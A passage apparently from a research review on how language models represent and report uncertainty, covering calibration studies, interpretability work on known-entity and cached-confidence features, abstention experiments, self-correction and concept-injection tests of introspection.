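The models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them, even though an answer a model strongly favours should be the easiest for it to predict and so avoid. Perhaps a model can predict such an answer but has trouble holding it back, as people do with a tempting answer. The game cannot measure these two abilities separately.

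### Long reasoning and self-assessment

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on 17 models that tested whether written reasoning improves self-assessment, as it might if it includes checking. According to Liu, Gani and colleagues, long reasoning improved the models' performance but made them worse at judging which of their answers were right. Training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones also lowered this metacognitive sensitivity. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the results may not extend to other kinds of problem.

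A model's sensitivity can fall after reasoning even if it checks its work just as well, because it has already corrected the mistakes it could detect. Suppose a model makes 30 mistakes in its first attempts and can detect 20 of them. If it answers at once, it can give those 20 low confidence and achieve a fairly high AUROC. If it reasons first and corrects all 20, only the 10 it cannot detect remain, and its AUROC falls to about chance even though its answers have improved. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring a model's confidence in its first answers before it starts correcting them, then checking whether it corrects the ones it doubted.

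### What a stated percentage measures

A model's confidence rating also depends on how the researcher asks for it. One study in the survey found that more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 made the ratings more informative. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models consistently stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, although their token probabilities better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore have low sensitivity partly because the model fails to report information it has.

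Training can reduce this failure. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had two models answer the same questions many times and measured how often each model gave the same answer. They then trained the models to state the accuracy usually associated with that level of consistency. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy across the test sets barely changed, so the improvement did not come from better answers.

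Training a model to give better confidence percentages did not reliably improve its ability to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve its percentages. Training on both tasks together helped more broadly. If both tasks relied on a single general sense of confidence, we would expect more transfer between them, unless the training mostly taught the models how to express a sense of confidence they already had.

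Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) drew on a psychological theory that people evaluate a situation along several dimensions. They had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on effort, ability, pleasantness and other dimensions. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did, while ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem added little. The most informative rating raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average, but the gain would be smaller in practice because that rating was chosen after seeing the results. The theory helped the researchers find a more useful question, though they don't claim that a model's rating of effort reflects anything like effort.

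### Which human patterns recur

Overconfidence is the human pattern that recurs most clearly in models, with exceptions such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the trivia questions. In the sketch game, people and ChatGPT were most overconfident about largely the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. The trivia questions showed no such pattern, so the similarity depends on the task.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and much less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared models with results from human psychology and, as Barkan and colleagues report, found that difficulty affected the models' calibration less. Someone who assumed that models were overconfident in the same way as people would therefore overestimate how much their calibration changes between easy and hard questions.

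It is harder to say whether models make anything like judgements of learning. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) gave people and ChatGPT models pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to a wrong interpretation that they then have to correct, and another sentence that either fitted it or did not. People's judgements reliably predicted memory, but the models' judgements did not. Liu, Gani and colleagues describe this as models failing to predict their own memory, but Huff and Ulakci call their method cross-agent prediction and compare the models' judgements with people's.

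The models' task was therefore closer to that of a teacher judging what a class will remember. The review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* treats this kind of judgment separately from judging one's own memory. A model could fail at this task and still monitor itself well. It is also unlikely to forget a sentence that is still in its context. A closer equivalent of the human experiment would train a model on new facts, ask it to predict which ones it will recall, and then test it without the facts in the prompt.

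## Uncertainty signals inside language models

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how a researcher asks for it, so testing the claim that models don't know what they don't know requires examining their activations as well as their answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a strong version of the claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He argues that models cannot notice when they are making something up because they "cannot represent truth in the first place". In his view, they can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy to earlier patterns in language.

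Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar ratings to people, but their reasons reflected patterns of wording, while people's reasons referred to facts and past events. This evidence concerns the reasons the models wrote down, which can differ from the computation behind their ratings. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, but it computed the sum differently.

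The argument also has a gap, because models might have an internal signal of uncertainty even if Quattrociocchi is right that they have no internal signal of truth. A model's internal state could reflect that a name is unfamiliar, or that the model has little evidence for one option over another, without representing whether the answer is true. A person can likewise doubt a guess without knowing the right answer.

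### Names that a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the names in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name into features, and gave each feature a score,

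$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

A feature could score well by detecting only obscure songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". The second feature was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

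To find out whether the models used these features, Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Without intervention, it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them and also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining.

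In another test, researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The edit gave the model no new facts but made it guess more often. This supports the prediction, drawn from the comparison with confabulating patients, that how often a model invents facts depends on more than how many facts it stores.

These interventions were large. The researchers added a vector about twice as long as the original activation vector, though they compared the results with those from adding random features at the same strength. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

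The features seem to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer. Attention in later layers carries facts about a name to the end of the question, and it focuses more strongly on known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even for known names. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the model could apparently distinguish familiar names before post-training. Post-training then seems to have linked this ability to refusal.

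A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicted errors on questions the model tried to answer. In a small Gemma chat model, they found one that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model had written anything. The feature is also active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

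### How a familiar name can lead to an invented fact

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that features that lead the model to say it has too little information are active by default when a user asks a question. Known-entity features suppress them when the question concerns something the model knows well. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, Claude consistently replied that he plays chess.

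The same thing can happen without intervention. When a user asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's name did. Those features suppressed the ones that would have led Claude to decline, so it produced a title that fitted Karpathy's field. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features enough, Claude declined to answer.

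Claude invented the title despite having a monitoring signal that was usually helpful. The signal responded to the familiarity of the name, but the question needed a specific fact. The traced features are only part of the mechanism. Strengthening Claude's unknown-name features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan, although the equivalent intervention worked on Gemma. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their natural strength to produce interesting effects.

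This error resembles the mistaken feeling of knowing that people can get from familiar words in a question. If the comparison holds for models, a model that does not know a fact should be more likely to invent an answer when the question contains a familiar name. The Karpathy case fits this prediction, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

The comparison to the human feeling of knowing has limits, even setting aside whether the model feels anything. People typically report that feeling after failing to recall an answer, whereas Claude's known-entity features respond to the name and help determine whether the model answers at all. A closer experiment would test whether those features predict which answers the model can pick out of a list after failing to produce them.

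### When a model computes its confidence

Familiarity with a question gives little information about whether a particular answer is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in answers it has already given. The researchers showed the model a trivia question with its own answer and asked for a rating in words, such as "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. The ratings were informative about whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

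Researchers at Google DeepMind compared two hypotheses about how a language model rates its confidence in an answer. In the first, the model computes its confidence only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. In the second, which they call cached retrieval, the model computes its confidence automatically as it finishes the answer, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it later.

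The two hypotheses make different predictions about the line break immediately after the answer. Activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break cannot reflect the later request for a rating. If they already encode the model's confidence and that information influences the rating, the model must have computed its confidence before processing the request.

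In the first test, steering, the researchers added the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers at different positions. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the later rating. Adding it at the colon just before the rating also changed the rating, but in later layers. It had no effect at the token right after the line break, which served as a control, or at the earlier colon where the model produces the first token of its answer.

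Next, they used activation patching to find which positions held enough information to produce a rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other trials, so the model could no longer assess the answer, and its ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. This brought back part of the original confidence when the position was the line break, but essentially none when it was the control position.

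Patching can show that a position is sufficient to influence the rating without showing that the rating normally depends on it. In a third test, often called noising, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Replacing them at the line break or the final colon partly disrupted the ratings, while replacing them at the control position again had no effect.

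All three results could have occurred if the line break held only a summary of the answer and later layers worked out the rating from it. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between trials. Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence, so the activations carried information about confidence as well as content.

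The table gives the layers at which these interventions had their effects.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching after corrupting the answer | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, rising after layer 30 |
| Noising | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 |
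| Swapping | Peaks at layer 26 | Appears in later layers |

Nearly full recovery at the colon is unsurprising, since the model computes its rating directly from the activations there. The consistent order of the layers is better evidence for caching, because information would have to reach the line break before moving to the colon.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. When the colon could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when it could not attend to an irrelevant position. When it could not attend to the line break, up to about 21% changed, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, mostly at layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to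 the line break and then to the colon.

These tests are strong evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before it is asked to. They are weaker evidence that it relies mainly on one stored value. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, blocking this connection had no effect, perhaps because the information could also travel through the more than 100 tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route, though not the only one, but the attention results alone don't support a claim that strong.

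The stored signal contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10.0% of the variation in the ratings, whereas the activations at the line break in layer 40 explained 38.0%. This is one reason the researchers favour a second-order account of the model's confidence. Even with this additional information, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75.

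The line break played a similar role on mathematics problems and exam questions, and in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also found it in Magistral Small, a model that reasoned in writing before answering. Noising the line break did not disrupt Magistral's ratings, apparently because many tokens in its reasoning also carried information about confidence.

### From confidence to abstention

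A model could have a confidence signal that affects its ratings but nothing else it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain from answering. The study gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

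In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after using a separate set of questions to rescale the probabilities to better match accuracy. They also asked each model separately for a verbal rating of its answer. Because the models could not abstain in this phase, neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

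The second phase added abstention as a fifth option. The researchers modelled the probability that a model would choose it as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}},$$

where $C$ is confidence from the first phase and $D$ measures how easy the question is, from the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. With confidence as the only predictor, $\beta_C$ for GPT-4o was −4.87. The curve is steepest where the chance of abstaining is 50%, and its slope there is $\beta_C/4$. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence therefore lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

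GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as difficulty, the question's wording and topic, or how much relevant text the researchers could find on Wikipedia, so GPT-4o was not just avoiding questions that looked hard. But confidence left most of the variation in its choices unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting choices) to 1 (perfect prediction).

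Abstaining also improved GPT-4o's accuracy less than one might expect, from 63.7% to 69.1% on the questions it answered. It got 637 questions right in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 566 and got only 300 right, so it gave up many answers that would have been correct. The instructions had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

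Correlation doesn't show that confidence affects whether the model abstains, so the third phase used steering. The researchers built a vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, and applied it to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push.

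The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how steering produced this change. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so a measure that includes the probability of abstaining nearly restates the outcome. The steering effect itself doesn't have this problem, but the vector came from trials that differed in how strongly Gemma tended to abstain as well as in its confidence in the answers.

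In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold $T$, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but its confidence in the first phase still had about as much influence as the threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely was approximately

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

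with both values in percent. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have $T_{50} = C$. GPT-4o at 80% confidence was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. It used its confidence in the right direction but was far more cautious than the instruction required.

Verbal ratings predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for confidence from token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the verbal ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models therefore seem to act partly on an evaluation that the answer probabilities do not capture.

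Probes of Gemma's activations just before it answered suggest that its verbal ratings and probability-based confidence have a common source. The probes predicted 39% of the variation in verbal ratings and 58% in probability-based confidence. In the trivia experiment, interventions at the equivalent position had no effect on verbal ratings. The question format may explain the difference, because the model can assess multiple-choice options before it picks one, but with an open question it has no answer to assess until it has written one. Probing also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so both findings can be right.

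The probes were much worse at predicting whether Gemma would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues found no signal of correctness that predicted abstention beyond the two measures of confidence. Gemma's abstentions depended on its confidence, which was only loosely related to whether it was right.

Models also need suitable instructions to act on the signal. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. In the fourth phase, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% until the researchers reworded the prompt. Of 20 rewordings, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

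### What answer probabilities represent

A score can predict accuracy without being a good measure of the evidence, because it might also depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues applied a test that neuroscientists developed for perceptual decisions in animals and people.

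Suppose a model has to say which of two patches in an image has the higher contrast. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference, positive if the right patch has more contrast. An ideal observer with noisy vision would receive

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. It would answer "right" if $d$ is positive and "left" if $d$ is negative, and it would be more confident the further $d$ is from zero. Researchers can't observe $d$ inside a model, so they used the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, $z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}}$. A model gives the same scores every time it sees the same image. The researchers therefore created variation by changing irrelevant details of the images, such as the exact positions of the patches.

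If the score difference tracks $d$, both it and the model's choices should shift steadily with $\Delta$. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger score difference should be right more often. A stricter prediction is that as images get easier, the size of the difference should grow for correct answers but shrink for wrong ones. On an easy image, noise has to overcome strong evidence to cause a mistake, and it will usually do so only narrowly, leaving $d$ close to zero. On a graph, the lines for correct and wrong answers diverge in a pattern neuroscientists call a folded X.

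Qwen 2.5 7B matched all these predictions on judgements of contrast, size and shape. On the contrast task, the slope of the score difference against evidence strength was +8.08 for correct answers and −1.11 for mistakes. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, also showed the folded X, except that the line for mistakes was flat when Gemma 3 12B judged contrast. The researchers excluded Gemma 4 12B's size judgements because they were close to chance.

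The pattern also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 12B compared the populations of two cities from memory. Qwen got only 61.8% of these comparisons right, so a model can perform poorly on a task and still have a confidence signal with the expected structure.

Another experiment on the contrast task told the model to abstain unless its answer was at least 60% likely to be right. It abstained 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose from 92.2% on all the original answers to 99.95% on the ones it kept. Its choices almost matched a rule that rejects the answers with the smallest score differences, so it was very good at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right. But 91.2% of the answers it rejected were right, so it should have kept far more of them under the 60% instruction, which makes this a failure of control rather than monitoring.

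The evidence was less clear when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about more complex blurred scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. The score difference helped predict which answers were right even after the researchers accounted for the blur. But when the models answered wrongly, the difference did not shrink as the images became clearer, and in one case it grew. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this counts against the models, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody has worked out how confident an ideal observer should be on this task.

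Even the full set of patterns cannot establish that the score difference represents the probability of being right. It could represent the strength of the evidence, regardless of how reliable that evidence is. These tasks varied strength and reliability together, and researchers would have to vary them separately to tell which interpretation is correct.

### Accurate, general and always available?

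These experiments refute the claim that language models have no internal signal of uncertainty, at least for the models tested. Most of the causal evidence comes from open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. However, a signal can influence behaviour and still be wrong, work on only some tasks, or miss certain kinds of error.

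Probes seem to offer the most direct evidence that models represent truth. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites work in which simple probes distinguish true from false statements and steering along a direction associated with truth makes answers more accurate. But it notes that these signals do not transfer to every task. A probe that works on one set of questions may have learned a feature that correlates with truth there, such as topic or phrasing.

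*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors that use a model's activations to identify invented content. No method was best across models, datasets and tasks. Performance fell substantially when a detector trained on one dataset was used on another, even when both contained similar questions. The detectors had probably learned cues specific to their training dataset.

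Better detectors may reduce the problem. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) select about 100 sparse-autoencoder features that favour wrong answers over right ones and train a probe on those features alone. They report that the detector outperformed existing methods in Gemma 2 9B on the dataset used for training and on a second one. This is encouraging, but success on one new dataset in one model falls far short of showing a general signal of truth.

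The problem may lie in what the activations represent as well as in the detectors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not the result is true. A model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may wrongly guess that she was born in Portland. It may also wrongly recall that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong association between him and the city.

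To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues prevented two open models from attending to the name in the question and measured how much the output changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the name if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and as unassociated otherwise. This sorting guarantees some similarity between associated errors and correct answers. But in separate interventions on the activations at the name and at the end of the question, they also found that both kinds of answer depended on similar processing.

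For Llama 3 8B, detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, with the lowest no better than chance. With training, models learned to decline 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones.

Associated errors, the undetected kind, were more common among mistakes about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided people, places and other subjects into three groups by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's mistakes on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular. This resembles Claude's mistake about Karpathy and is broader evidence that a model can fail to detect that it lacks a particular fact when the name is familiar.

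These findings partly support Quattrociocchi's premise, since a signal that tracks recall does not measure whether an answer is true. But they count against his conclusion, because the same signal identifies many invented answers about unfamiliar subjects.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found such errors across models and datasets by checking whether models had the relevant knowledge and measuring the certainty of their answers. *HACK* (2025) finds the same kind of error in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The cases form a consistent group, so chance variation cannot explain them.

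In De Neys's account of human thinking, people start to deliberate when their uncertainty passes a threshold. A model that always followed this rule would still fail to check its most confident mistakes, including those it had the knowledge to correct.

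## Whether these signals amount to self-monitoring

A model can have a confidence signal, and act on it, without monitoring itself. If Gemma has much stronger evidence for one city than for another, the difference measures how confident it should be, and no further computation has to evaluate the choice. This confidence is first-order, because it comes directly from the signal that produced the answer. Second-order confidence comes from a further computation that evaluates the answer and can draw on other information. A first-order signal could still trigger further processing, as a conflict between two intuitions does in De Neys's account. But a system could not use that signal to detect that the answer it has just given is worse than another one.

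### Errors that a single signal cannot catch

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out the two accounts for human decisions in 2017. In a first-order system, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) explain in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, one signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. If $p_i$ is the system's probability for option $i$ and $a$ is the option it chooses, then

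$$a = \arg\max_i p_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_a \ge p_j \ \text{ for every other option } j.$$

The system can be unsure of its answer, but it always rates that answer at least as highly as any other. By contrast, a person who hits the wrong key while typing often knows it at once, without looking at the screen.

Doubt alone is weaker evidence of a second signal than catching errors that the system's original probabilities don't single out, or replacing those errors with better answers. With ten options, a first-order system might give its top option a probability of only 0.3 and correctly report that it is probably wrong.

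Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma answered without written reasoning, always taking the most probable token, and rated its confidence. Given its answer in a new prompt, it judged whether the answer was correct and gave a second one. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its correct ones.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. If a first-order system's probabilities rank its answers correctly, it can't gain on average by switching to its runner-up, so Gemma's second answers seem to have used other information. But the new prompt may have changed which facts Gemma retrieved, and taking the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable complete answer.

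The pattern of caught errors is better evidence of self-monitoring. The probabilities of an answer's tokens did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its confidence rating did (0.74). A probe of the activations at the line break after the answer, where Gemma stores information about its confidence, reached 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward measures.

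The line break also contained some information about which errors Gemma could fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and its confidence ratings hardly predicted which new answers were right. The probe predicted this slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.61, and reached 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

To test causation, the researchers used the same patching method as in the confidence experiments. Corrupting the answer nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from wrong ones ($d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09), and restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of it. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

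These results are good evidence of second-order confidence in Fleming and Daw's sense. Gemma evaluates a finished answer partly using information that did not determine the answer. Whether that counts as self-monitoring depends on what else the term requires, which researchers have already debated in work on animals.

### The precedent of uncertain monkeys

J. David Smith and colleagues gave animals difficult perceptual judgements and let them skip trials. The animals tended to skip the hardest ones. In 2001, Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys choose between taking a memory test and accepting a less attractive but certain reward. The monkeys remembered better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Both results suggested that animals know when they are unsure.

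The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that an animal could do all this without representing its own mind. A monkey with a faint memory only weakly expects to succeed, so it may prefer a small, certain reward to a larger one it might not get. This requires beliefs of different strengths about the world, but no beliefs about those beliefs. The same explanation fits a language model that abstains or passes a question to a teammate when its evidence is weak.

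Also in 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported that neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex tracked how uncertain the rats' choices between smells were. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this work as an example of the neural evidence the debate needed in addition to behavioural evidence. The rat study showed that animals have an internal confidence signal, but Carruthers's objection still applies to the question of what that signal represents. The folded X pattern in Qwen's answer scores leaves the same question open, because an observer with a single noisy signal would also produce it.

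### Injecting a thought

Researchers studying confidence ask a model about its answers, whereas Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models about their activations. To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations on some trials, and asked on every trial whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

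At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models with standard training falsely reported one. When injected with a vector taken from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 described something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring its state from its own words.

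Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Claude more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward yes. Another possibility was that they made Claude more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it was the easiest way to do so. But Claude still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked even if it detected nothing.

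In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude did something closer to checking an answer. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it, like the people who defended a choice of photograph they had never made. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to compare the words in its reply with an earlier record of what it was about to write.

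Lindsey cautions that failures were the norm, that the setting was unlike anything models meet in training or use, and that many details in Claude's reports may be invented. To count as introspection, Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, without the model inferring that state from its own output. The report must also come from a representation that the model is in that state, rather than from the state's direct influence on the next word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that Claude meets this last requirement. A mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context could account for the detections.

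### Strange states without an injection

Singh and colleagues think such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two things. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using internal states isn't enough, since a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative does that too. A program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold, without representing its activations as activations.

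Singh and colleagues found that some earlier experiments had not established even privileged access. In work by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels that the researchers had calculated from its activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Many of the sentences described ethical or unethical acts, and the labels largely followed that difference, so a model could predict them from the meaning of the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe that defined the activation labels, so that the new labels still described the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B then did little better than always guessing the more common label.

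When the labels came from the main directions along which activations varied, classifiers given only the first layer's input vectors matched or outperformed the model.

The same control weakened a claim about conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the models represented the true and false answers internally. The models could partly predict which of three levels each measurement fell into. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the two names in each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers predicted the level correctly 50% of the time for the true answer and 55% for the false one, compared with 46% and 54% for the model itself. The measurements may simply depend on how well known the names are.

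Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But every injected state in Lindsey's design was also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

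This undermines the claim that these models detect interventions on their activations in particular. Its implications for introspection are less clear. When a model has no option to name the prompt as the source, "injected thought" is a reasonable description of an obsession that someone else has just supplied. When it has that option, it could find the answer by reading the prompt, so its failure may reflect a poor grasp of the task. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might represent a state but not its source, and that passing their test would not prove introspection either. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient and leave open whether models can introspect.

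### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, support part of this critique with different evidence. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, with no false positives from either. But the models correctly named the concept on at most about 14% of trials. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

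The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had some access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show how fragile the effect is. At many layers, Qwen with an injection was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, on 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than it made this false claim at that layer, so they think some real detection remains.

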